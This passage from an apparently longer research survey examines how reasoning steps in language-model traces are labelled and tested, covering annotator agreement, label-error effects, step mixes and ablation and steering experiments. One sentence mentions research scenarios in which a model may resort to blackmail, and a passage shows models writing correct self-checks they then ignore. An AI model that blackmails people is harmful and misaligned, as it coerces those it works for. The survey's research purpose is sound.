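6. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorted the openings into K groups. It places K centres among the embeddings, assigns every opening to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats until the groups settle. Lee and colleagues tried every K from 6 to 11, with 30 different starts, and chose 7.
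7. A language model named and described each group after reading its 12 most frequent openings and five example spans.

Once the groups exist, labelling a new trace only means looking up its openings in a table. The whole corpus takes less than two minutes. The seven groups, which Lee and colleagues call operators, are:

| Operator | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | let me think; let me check; let me verify |
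| Qualifying | hmm; but the problem; but let me |
| Grounding | I need to; the question is; looking at |
| Inferring | so the answer; thus final answer |
| Hypothesizing | alternatively perhaps; so perhaps |
| Backtracking | wait; wait no; wait let me |
| Constraining | we need to; now we need |

None of the seven operators is verification. Lee and colleagues say that embedding whole phrases correctly separates "let me think" from "let me verify", but both ended up among the typical openings of Initiating. In one of their labelled traces, a model looking for an equation's integer roots writes "Wait, but let me double-check my calculations". This counts as Backtracking, and the recalculation that follows counts as Grounding. Hypothesizing is fairly close to exploration, so the operators could help show whether exploration grows with the budget, but they can't settle whether verification does.

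The label also depends on how a span opens, regardless of what follows. In the same trace, "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" is labelled Hypothesizing, although it draws a firm conclusion. If a model starts a long calculation with "alternatively perhaps", everything up to the next recognised opening counts as one Hypothesizing span.

Lee and colleagues describe all the traces in their corpus as raw, but two of the 12 models are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation, Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, so some of the patterns attributed to these two models may come from the summaries.

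### Agreement and kappa

To find out whether labels are any good, researchers usually compare two annotators on the same steps. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when one type is much more common than the others. Suppose two annotators each decide whether 100 sentences are verification:

| | B: verification | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: verification** | 8 | 6 | 14 |
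| **A: something else** | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 8 + 82 = 90 sentences. But if B had labelled everything "something else" without reading it, the two would still have agreed on 86. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both annotators kept their label totals but assigned the labels at random. In the example, both would choose verification for 0.14 × 0.12 = 1.7% of the sentences and something else for 0.86 × 0.88 = 75.7%, so pₑ is about 0.774. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which is exactly what the annotator who never reads gets, means agreement no better than chance.

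Li and colleagues compared labels from four language models with human labels for all the responses to 9 of their 100 problems. They report 7,067 sentences in this set, but the entries in GPT-5's confusion matrix, a table of human labels against the model's, add up to 7,799. The smaller number may cover only the reasoning models, which would fit the published accuracies. GPT-5's labels matched the human labels on 86.3% of the sentences, with a kappa of about 0.83.

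*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports higher agreement but a slightly lower kappa. Its annotator sorted 1,000 reflection steps into types such as confirming rechecks, correcting rechecks and rethinks, and matched a human expert on 88.7% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply that chance would produce about 40% agreement, compared with 20% for GPT-5's labels. All 1,000 steps had already been identified as reflections, so the test also gives little evidence of how many reflections an annotator would miss in a full trace.

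Lee and colleagues validated their operators without human labels. They gave language models the name, description and 12 typical openings of each operator, then asked them to sort 350 new spans, 50 per operator. The three models they used as judges sorted 70% to 76% of the spans correctly, compared with the 14% expected from guessing. The researchers chose the number of operators using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was highest with seven operators (0.693), but it was higher with nine (0.648) than with eight (0.611). Seven is a reasonable choice, but such uneven scores don't establish that models reason with seven distinct operators.

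These results show that the groups are coherent enough for another language model to recognise. But a judge that has seen the typical openings can often match a span by its first words, so the results don't establish that the labels describe what a span does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges have their own biases.

### How labelling errors change the shares

Overall agreement says little about whether the share of a particular type is right. The confusion matrices published by Li and colleagues make it possible to work out what share of the same sentences each annotator gave to each type:

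| | Human labels | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human labels | | 86.3% | 86.1% | 80.9% |
| Kappa | | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Share of Verify | 14.7% | 16.0% | 11.0% | 18.1% |
| Share of Explore | 8.4% | 8.7% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Share of Monitor | 5.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 label steps with almost equal accuracy, but GPT-5 finds nearly 50% more verification steps. Someone who labelled short traces with one model and long traces with the other could report a large change in verification that came entirely from switching annotators.

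These shifts follow a simple rule. Call the true share of a type t, the fraction of its steps that the annotator recognises r, and the fraction of all other steps that wrongly receive its label f. Then:

observed share = t × r + (1 − t) × f

With several step types, a label's observed share is the sum, over all true types, of each type's true share multiplied by the fraction of its steps that receive that label. The observed mix is therefore the true mix multiplied by the confusion matrix, with each row of the matrix converted to fractions.

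Labelling errors distort the measured shares of rare types most, because even a low error rate on a common type can produce more false labels for a rare type than there are real cases. Suppose a trace has 1,000 sentences, of which 600 are calculations and 20 are monitoring. The annotator recognises 18 of the 20 monitoring sentences but also labels 4% of the calculations as monitoring, which adds 24. The measured share of monitoring is then 4.2%, more than twice the true 2%, and most of the monitoring labels are wrong. If another trace of the same length also has 600 calculations but only 10 monitoring sentences, the same error rates give 9 + 24 = 33 monitoring labels, so the measured share falls by only about a fifth when the true share halves.

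GPT-5, by contrast, labelled none of the 2,666 calculating sentences in the human-labelled set as Monitor. It did label 42 planning sentences as Monitor, and 53 of the 445 monitoring sentences as Verify. If a larger budget led a model to write more remarks like "hold on", GPT-5 would probably label some of the additional ones as Verify.

An error rate that stays the same at every length usually blurs a change without inventing one. The greater danger for a comparison between budgets is an error rate that changes with length. Suppose verification makes up 10% of both short and long traces, and the annotator always recognises 90% of the checks. In short traces it wrongly labels 2% of the other steps as checks, but in long ones, where it more easily loses track of the argument, 7%:

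- Short traces: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
- Long traces: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 15.3%

Verification seems to have grown by more than 40%, although the model's behaviour is the same. Labelling errors can also hide a real increase. If the true share rises from 10% to 15%, but the annotator recognises only 60% of the checks in long traces and wrongly labels 2% of other steps as checks at both lengths, the observed shares are 10.8% and 10.7%.

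Some evidence suggests that annotation is less accurate on longer traces. GPT-5 matched the human labels on 89.3% of sentences from models that answer directly, but on 86.0% of those from reasoning models, whose responses are usually several times longer. Length may not be the cause, since the two groups also differ in what they write. Still, a researcher can't assume that an annotator tested on short traces will do as well on long ones.

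If researchers know the error rates, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share as (observed share − f) / (r − f). For the long traces in the first example, this gives (0.153 − 0.07) / (0.90 − 0.07) = 10%, which matches the true share. To estimate the error rates, they need human labels for a sample of steps from every budget they compare. The sample must be large if the step type is rare. If 1,000 sentences contain 20 cases of monitoring and the annotator finds 18, the estimated recognition rate is 90%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 97%.

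## What the labels show about how models solve problems

Li and colleagues drew their 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, matching the collection's proportions across areas of mathematics. ThinkARM's labels for the 15 models' responses show what the models used their tokens for, in what order, and how the mix of step types differed between correct and wrong solutions.

### Where the tokens go

The table gives the percentage of tokens in each step type for six of the 15 models. Li and colleagues count Qwen3-32B as two models because users can turn its reasoning on or off.

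| | Analyze | Implement | Explore | Verify | Other types | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.8 | 36.4 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 9,250 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 25.6 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 12,931 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 27.8 | 37.5 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 14.2 | 9,957 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 13.0 | 65.8 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 2,649 |
| Phi-4 | 15.7 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 1,316 |
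| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 40.8 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 29.2 | 690 |

The seven reasoning models with open traces each spent 9% to 12% of their tokens on verification and 9% to 14% on exploration. Models that answer directly spent less than 5% on verification and less than 3% on exploration. Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B with reasoning off fit Li and colleagues' description of the direct models as strongly focused on calculation, but GPT-4o's share of calculation was only slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1's. GPT-4o spent more of its short responses on planning, restating the problem and giving the answer.

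The two rows for Qwen3-32B come closest to a comparison between budgets. With reasoning on, the share of verification tripled and the share of exploration rose about twelvefold. Calculation took up a smaller share, although the model wrote nearly three times as many tokens of it. But turning on reasoning also switches the model to a style of writing it learned in training, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a model that is already reasoning gets a larger budget.

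The profiles of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look much like those of direct models, but they cover only the final answers, which leave out much of the reasoning. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) labelled both the traces and the answers of seven open models, using six levels of thinking from education research: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Evaluating, which includes verification, made up 18.8% of the steps in the traces and 5.4% of those in the answers.

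The mix also varies by area of mathematics. Li and colleagues report that verification's share was 19.6% in geometry and 11.4% in applied mathematics. They call these token shares, but monitoring's share is higher in every area than in any model, which is impossible if the tables by area and by model count the same thing. The figures by area are probably shares of sentences, since monitoring remarks are short and so make up a larger share of sentences than of tokens.

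### Analysis first, checking last

To see when each step type occurs, Li and colleagues divided every trace into 25 slices of equal length. Restating the problem happens mostly at the start. Analysis, planning and exploration also come mostly early but decline more slowly. Calculation peaks in the middle, and verification rises steadily towards the end. Monitoring is most common near the beginning and the end.

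Their curves show how each step type is distributed across the trace, not how much of each slice it fills. Suppose a trace has 3,600 tokens of calculation and 1,000 of verification, and its last fifth contains 500 tokens of calculation and 400 of verification. That fifth holds 40% of the verification but only 14% of the calculation, so the verification curve is much higher there, even though the model still uses more tokens for calculation.

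Zoumpoulidi and colleagues divided each trace into ten slices and measured the mix of step types in each. For two Qwen3 models, evaluating rises from near zero at the start to about half of all steps at the end. The rise also appears in tasks on logic and adjective order. Phi-4-Reasoning, however, does little evaluating at any point. Its traces often end by repeating the answer and the required format, which is labelled as remembering. The annotator and labels differ from those in ThinkARM, so the late rise in checking is unlikely to come from one labelling scheme.

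It is less certain that exploration is concentrated early in the trace. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the wording of a trace usually becomes steadily more confident as the model approaches its answer. ThinkARM's exploration label depends largely on tentative wording, so some of the decline in exploration may reflect a change of tone.

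Checking can become more common toward the end of a trace without taking up a larger share of longer traces. If a model always spends the last fifth of its trace on checks, their share is the same at 2,000 tokens and at 20,000. That share would grow only if a bigger budget lengthened the last phase by a larger factor than the rest of the trace.

### Loops between exploring, monitoring and verifying

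Li and colleagues also looked for short sequences of step types that set reasoning traces apart from other text. They made two comparisons, one with the final answers that reasoning models write after their traces and one with the responses of direct models. They scored each sequence by its mutual information, which measures how much its presence or absence reveals about the kind of text:

I(X;G) = Σ p(x,g) log [ p(x,g) / (p(x) p(g)) ]

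Here x is 1 if the sequence occurs in a text and 0 if it doesn't, g is the kind of text (trace or final answer), and the sum covers all four combinations of x and g. A sequence that is equally common in both kinds scores 0. One that occurs in 80 of 100 traces and 10 of 100 final answers scores about 0.28, using natural logarithms. The score doesn't show which kind of text contains the sequence more often, so Li and colleagues checked that separately.

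Exploration followed by monitoring ("Maybe symmetry helps. Hmm.") scored highest in both comparisons, with 0.29 and 0.25. Exploration after monitoring and exploration after verification also scored well. Li and colleagues conclude that models often return to exploring after a check instead of settling on an answer.

The scores are weaker evidence for such loops than they seem. All 20 of the top-scoring sequences include exploration, which is rare in final answers and direct responses, so almost any sequence containing it would help to tell the texts apart. Longer texts are also more likely to contain a given sequence, and the method records only whether it occurs at least once. If 1 in 100 transitions went from exploration to monitoring in both kinds of text, that sequence would appear in about 18% of texts with 20 transitions and 98% of texts with 400.

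Lee and colleagues examined how much such interruptions change the course of a solution. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the scope of 1,294 spans labelled Backtracking in traces on graduate-level science questions. It classified 85% as rechecking a single calculation or claim, 13% as reopening a particular case or sub-question, and 1.6% as abandoning the overall approach. Results for 192 Hypothesizing spans were similar. If backtracking means leaving a line of work, at most about one in seven of the Backtracking spans qualifies. Most of the others are closer to verification or self-correction.

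### What changes on easier problems

Li and colleagues labelled four models' responses to 50 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The table compares the percentage of tokens with each label on these problems and on the olympiad problems.

| | Explore, olympiad | Explore, grade-school | Verify, olympiad | Verify, grade-school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
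| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 11.6 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Exploration fell in all four, but verification varied. DeepSeek-R1's verification share dropped slightly, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning on spent more than half of its tokens checking. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B checks proportionally more when the calculation is easy. The exact figure may not be very stable, since the sample has only 50 problems. If the shares pool the tokens from all problems, as they do for the olympiad set, a few traces with very long stretches of rechecking could account for much of that figure.

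Other Qwen3 models also check a lot on easy material. Of the seven models that Zoumpoulidi and colleagues studied, the two Qwen3 models did the most evaluating, at 26% and 23% of steps. About 84% of the problems were at grade-school level, and half of those used larger numbers to make the arithmetic harder. On the study's competition problems, the models generally spent less of the trace applying procedures and more analysing.

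Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, studied 8,262 problems from several fields. DeepSeek-R1's traces were more likely to contain shifts of perspective, and conflicts between perspectives, on harder problems. This was true whether a language model rated the difficulty or Kim and colleagues estimated it from the error rates of ordinary models. Shifting perspective resembles exploration, so the result is consistent with the lower exploration shares on GSM8K. However, the study measured whether a behaviour occurred at all in a trace, which is more likely in longer traces.

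### Which steps go with correct answers

Li and colleagues then asked which features of a trace predict a correct answer. They took 500 traces from five reasoning models and described each trace by its length, the share of each step type and the number of transitions between every pair of types. They used these features to estimate the odds of a correct answer with a Lasso logistic regression, which sets the weights of less useful features to zero.

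All the features are on a common scale, so each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in its feature while the others stay the same. With a coefficient of −0.54, that increase multiplies the odds by e^−0.54, or about 0.58, a 42% decrease.

| Feature | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploration | −0.54 | −42% |
| Exploration followed by verification | −0.45 | −36% |
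| Exploration followed by monitoring | +0.41 | +51% |
| Total tokens | −0.36 | −30% |
| Exploration followed by analysis | +0.31 | +36% |
| Answer followed by verification | +0.22 | +25% |
| Share of verification | +0.21 | +23% |

Li and colleagues interpret this to mean that, after suggesting an idea, a model more often pauses or analyses the problem again in correct solutions. In wrong solutions, it more often checks the idea before working it out, or goes straight to an answer.

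That reading is plausible, but the regression has more than 70 features and only 500 traces. Many of the features overlap, so Lasso may keep one and drop another that is nearly equivalent. The coefficients could be quite different in a new sample. Li and colleagues also don't report how well the regression predicts correctness in traces it wasn't fitted to.

Lee and colleagues divided their seven operators into a committal group (Initiating, Grounding, Inferring and Constraining) and a reflective group (Qualifying, Hypothesizing and Backtracking). For each trace, they subtracted the reflective share from the committal share. They called a problem easy if more than two thirds of their 12 models solved it and hard if fewer than one third did.

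| | Average gap in correct traces | Average gap in wrong traces | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 44.2 points | 7.5 points | 0.76 |
| Hard problems | 30.4 points | 34.9 points | 0.48 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace has a larger gap than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. On easy problems, reflective steps made up about 28% of correct traces and 46% of wrong ones. On hard problems, the two shares were almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant.

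Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection harms performance on easy problems and may help on hard ones. Their evidence for hard problems is that the later parts of wrong attempts contained more conclusions and fewer hypotheses than the later parts of correct ones. None of the operators represents verification, so these findings don't establish whether checking helps.

### Why these are only correlations

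Problem difficulty can make a step type correlate with wrong answers even if the step does no harm. In the invented example below, models explore more on hard problems and also fail more often on them.

| | Little exploration | Much exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 19 of 20 correct (95%) |
| Hard problems | 4 of 20 correct (20%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
| **All problems** | **76 of 100 correct (76%)** | **43 of 100 correct (43%)** |

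On both easy and hard problems, traces with more exploration do better. When the two groups are combined, these traces do far worse, because most of them come from hard problems. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Li and colleagues did not control for difficulty in their regression, so their coefficient of −0.54 for exploration could have the same cause.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors late in a chain of thought carried through to the answer less often than early ones (22.5% compared with 33.5%). But among cases with three or four steps left, late errors carried through slightly more often (30.6% compared with 29.4%), largely because many of these cases came from a harder set of tasks.

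Sorting problems into easy and hard groups only partly controls for difficulty, so Lee and colleagues also compared correct and wrong traces on the same problem. A small neural network that read only the sequence of operators ranked a correct trace above a wrong one about 70% of the time. Ranking by the share of Backtracking alone was right 59% of the time, and ranking by trace length at most 55%. But the traces for each problem came from 12 different models, so the network may have learned to recognise the stronger models by their habits without learning which habits help.

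Zoumpoulidi and colleagues controlled for the model by keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong traces for each model on each set of problems, though individual problems could still differ in difficulty. In their regression, moving from applying to evaluating was associated with correct answers, while moving back and forth between analysing and evaluating was associated with wrong ones. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.613. Using the step types raised it to 0.676, but accuracy barely changed (62.3% to 63.1%).

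*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares 105 pairs of responses, each pair to a shared problem that Llama3-8B got wrong and Qwen3-14B got right. The failing traces combined dense verification with early commitment to an answer, and the paper warns against taking dense verification as a sign of deeper reasoning. However, any difference between the failing and successful traces could simply be a difference between Llama and Qwen. Comparing one model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would rule out differences in both model and problem.

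Failure may also cause the extra steps. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that in most wrong traces, the first error comes early and is followed by a long run of plausible steps that build on it. A model that has made a mistake may keep finding contradictions and rechecking its work. Checking would then correlate with failure in the data even if it were the model's best chance of recovering.

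*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that wrong traces on 2024 AIME problems had roughly two and a half to three times as many clusters of backtracking as correct ones, depending on the definition. More of these clusters also began near the end of the trace. Length alone doesn't seem to explain such differences. *Know When to Stop* (2026) grouped 960 traces from a single model by length, and within each group the model recomputed numbers more often in the wrong traces. This doesn't show whether the recomputing led to the failures or followed from them.

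### Families of models and their copies

Models' traces differ in recognisable ways. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 12 models wrote a trace, and it was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Most of its errors were between related models. For example, it attributed 41% of one model's traces to another model, and both had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The classifier could use the wording of the phrases that opened each span as well as the sequence of operators, so its accuracy doesn't show that the mix of steps alone identifies a model.

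Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Li and colleagues conclude that it transfers the structure of the teacher's reasoning, because three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had profiles close to R1's. Their figures make this less convincing. Turning R1's profile into that of a distilled model would require moving between 6.2% and 7.2% of its tokens to other types, compared with 5.8% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and 5.0% for Phi-4-Reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning is closer to R1 than the distilled models are, even though it learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. The similarity may therefore be typical of reasoning models on olympiad problems.

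Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found larger differences between R1 and its students, on mostly easier problems. The table gives the ThinkARM results as percentages of tokens and the levels-of-thinking results as percentages of steps.

| | Implement (ThinkARM) | Verify (ThinkARM) | Applying | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4 | 10.2 | 32.9 | 18.6 |
| Distilled, Qwen 1.5B | 34.4 | 11.4 | 35.6 | 21.0 |
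| Distilled, Qwen 7B | 36.5 | 12.0 | 43.9 | 14.1 |
| Distilled, Llama 8B | not tested | not tested | 44.2 | 9.3 |

In the second study, the smallest student's mix of steps was fairly close to R1's, while the two larger students applied procedures more and evaluated less. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues suggest that this shift may grow with the size of the student, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The differences between the studies could also come from the labels or the problems. For example, Phi-4-Reasoning looked ordinary under ThinkARM on olympiad problems but was the clear outlier in the second study, with 28% of its steps labelled as remembering.

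*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on Claude's records. The distilled agent used all of Claude's types of action, but relied on a few of them more heavily than Claude did.

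## Testing whether a labelled step does what its label says

In the invented trace about hens and goats, the model changes its answer after one check and keeps it after another. Both checks get the same label, but the label doesn't show whether either check affected the answer. The model might have settled on its answer before checking it, or written a correct check and then ignored it.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a model ignoring a correct self-check. Zhao, Sun and colleagues altered numbers earlier in the trace but left the check in place, and the model still gave a wrong answer. In another trace with altered numbers, the model followed the check and got the right answer. Correlations between step types and correct answers can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers have instead tracked the answer through the trace, removed or altered steps, judged how much a revision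 changes, and looked for the step types in the network's internal activity.

### Does the answer change after a check?

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 426 candidates to be correctly marked. Kang and colleagues treated everything after the first candidate as reflection and compared each candidate with the next. They called a stretch of reflection confirmatory if the answer stayed right or the same wrong answer was repeated, and corrective if a wrong answer became right.

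More than 90% of the reflection was confirmatory, and usually less than 2% was corrective. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less effective than it is, because it includes reflection that follows a right answer, when there is nothing to correct. Suppose 850 of 1,000 stretches of reflection follow a right answer and 150 follow a wrong one, and the model repairs 20 of the 150. Then 2% of all stretches are corrective, but the model has repaired 13% of the errors. The figure also understates the effect of reflection when a trace corrects its answer once and then confirms it six times, because only one of the seven stretches counts as corrective, even though that correction decided the outcome.

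Still, repairs seem rare even when a candidate answer is wrong. In two small models that Kang and colleagues trained on other models' traces, the next candidate after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

Reflection in this sense includes a fresh attempt by another method and excludes any check that comes before the first answer, so it differs from verification. *Self-Verification Dilemma* covers checks throughout the trace. GPT-5 annotated the traces, separating rechecks, which test an earlier result, from rethinks, which revise the approach. It then judged whether each recheck had found and corrected an error. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result.

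To test whether models needed these rechecks, the researchers suppressed them. A small classifier detected sentences that began a recheck, and a program inserted a remark that the result needed no further checking. A selective version first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in a collection of 10,000 earlier ones, and inserted the remark only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. The table shows the average changes on five sets of mathematics problems.

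| | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Length | Accuracy, selective suppression | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in all three models. Selective suppression achieved most of the saving with little or no loss of accuracy, although differences of less than a point could be due to chance. This suggests that most of the accuracy gain from rechecking comes from a minority of rechecks. However, the remark inserted to suppress a check also states that the result is fine, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

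The size of the useful minority of rechecks is uncertain. GPT-5 classified about 30% of the 10,000 stored rechecks as necessary, compared with 5% to 15% in the main analysis. The stored rechecks came from different problems, and the researchers had discarded unclear cases, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on the sample.

### What happens without the step?

Following the answer through a trace doesn't show what the model would have done without the check. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, estimated this by having a model rewrite the rest of a trace many times:

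1. They generated 100 continuations from just before a sentence, where the model could write something else instead, and 100 from just after it.
2. From the first set, they kept only the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original.
3. They compared the final answers in the two sets.

Their measure of a sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

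D = Σ p(a) ln [ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the proportion of continuations without the sentence that end in answer a, and q(a) is the proportion with it. Suppose half of the continuations without the sentence end in 19 and half in 20, while with it 90% end in 19 and 10% in 20. The sentence then scores 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. A sentence that makes no difference to the answers scores 0.

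Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The traces covered 10 problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one right and one wrong attempt at each. Plans scored higher than calculations and recalled facts, as did expressions of uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking. Self-checks, which tended to come in the second half of the trace, also scored low.

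In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four binary digits each make 20. It then rechecked this by converting the number to decimal and then to binary, which gave the correct answer of 19. The leading 6 needs only three binary digits. The sentence that began the conversion sharply raised the proportion of continuations that reached the right answer.

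An older test, in which the model is interrupted and must answer at once, did not show the importance of this sentence. At that point the model had only started the conversion. In the older test, calculations were the most important type of sentence in the study, so the ranking of step types depends on which test is used.

Resampling reveals little about late checks. Bogdan and colleagues left out everything after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and many confirmations come after that point. Including them would have changed little, since they score near zero on a measure based on changed answers.

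Later steps may draw on a self-check even when the answer stays the same, a use that this measure doesn't detect. Evidence from attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to later text in the network, suggests this. Some heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and self-checks were among the sentence types they focused on most.

Zhao and colleagues kept each step in place but slightly changed the numbers in it. After the step, they forced an answer and measured the model's confidence in the answer it had given at the end of the full trace. Their True-Thinking Score is:

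TTS = ½ (|N| + |S|)

N is the change in confidence when researchers alter the step but leave the preceding text intact, and it tests whether the step is necessary. S is the change in confidence when they alter the step and also numbers in the preceding text, and it tests whether the step can support the answer on its own.

The second part, S, matters when a check repeats an earlier calculation. Altering only the check might lower the model's confidence from 0.92 to 0.90, because the original calculation is still there. If the original is altered, confidence might be 0.40 with the check intact and 0.10 with the check altered too. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.16, and almost all of it comes from S.

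Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it contributes very little, which they define as a score of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most of these were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks, so verification steps are not the only ones that can fail to do what their labels say. The scores seem to reflect which steps a model needs. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy when they deleted high-scoring ones.

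A low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. Because the model has to answer immediately, the score misses the later value of a sentence that starts a useful new line of reasoning. A model may also disregard an altered check because it detects that the numbers are wrong, in which case the low score reflects good error detection.

Deleting a step can also make it seem less important than it is, because models often restate the same idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea was absent from the whole trace, then measured the effect. In scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, all sentence types seemed about equally important with ordinary resampling, but planning sentences seemed more important than the rest with this method.

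Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, while inserting sentences the model could plausibly have written itself had a much larger effect. This is a reason for caution about any test that edits a trace by hand. Their main cases were decisions rather than mathematics problems, but repeated checks raise the same difficulty. If a model checks a result five times, deleting any one check may change nothing, even if the model needs at least one of them.

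### How far does a revision reach?

The model gave up its approach in only 1.6% of the Backtracking spans that Lee and colleagues sorted by scope, although the word "backtracking" suggests that it would. Their judge saw the whole trace with the relevant passage marked, so it could take account of what the model did after writing "wait". Backtracking rarely lasted more than one span and usually led straight into a phrase such as "let me check".

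This is good evidence that a count of backtracks greatly overstates how often a model changes its approach. It doesn't show that changes of approach are rare, because the sample contained only spans that opened with certain phrases, such as "wait" or "alternatively", and a model can switch methods without writing them.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, by contrast, rechecks made up only about 40% to 58% of Qwen3-8B's reflective steps in mathematics, and the rest were rethinks or unclear cases. But this study and that of Lee and colleagues may differ mainly in what they count as a change of approach. A rethink can be a revised assumption or a reorganised argument as well as an abandoned plan. *Self-Verification Dilemma* also used GPT-5 to select reflective steps by their meaning, while Lee and colleagues relied on opening words.

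The scope of a revision also doesn't determine whether the answer changes. A model can change its final result by correcting one sign, or try a completely new method and get the same result. In the problem about binary digits, the model started only to recheck its answer of 20, but the recheck led it to change that answer.

### Step types inside the network

All these judgments are based on the text. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same behaviours in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a token.

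They had three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 work on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the steps. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations over the passages with that label, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over all the text:

steering vector = average activation during the behaviour − overall average activation

They then added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector increased backtracking's share of the tokens, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples had the same effect on those behaviours. Most behaviours had clearly different vectors, which suggests that the labels correspond to distinctions within the network.

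A vector that only made the word "wait" more likely could also increase the amount of text that GPT-4o labels as backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested this explanation by taking a backtracking vector from a base model, before any training in long reasoning, and applying it to the reasoning model built from it. The vector produced backtracking without directly making words like "wait" more likely. Vectors from later layers did make such words more likely, but steered the model less effectively.

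These experiments show that researchers can increase or decrease a behaviour, but not that the additional backtracking helps. They also provide little evidence about verification, which isn't one of Venhoff and colleagues' categories, though testing examples comes closest.

Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing what a step does. They computed a vector from the difference between steps with high and low True-Thinking Scores, then applied it to self-checks that were correct but that a model had ignored in favour of earlier errors. At the most effective layer, the model reached the right answer in about 51% of these cases. A model can therefore write a correct check without using it, and changing its activations can sometimes make it use the check.

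### What a confirming check may still do

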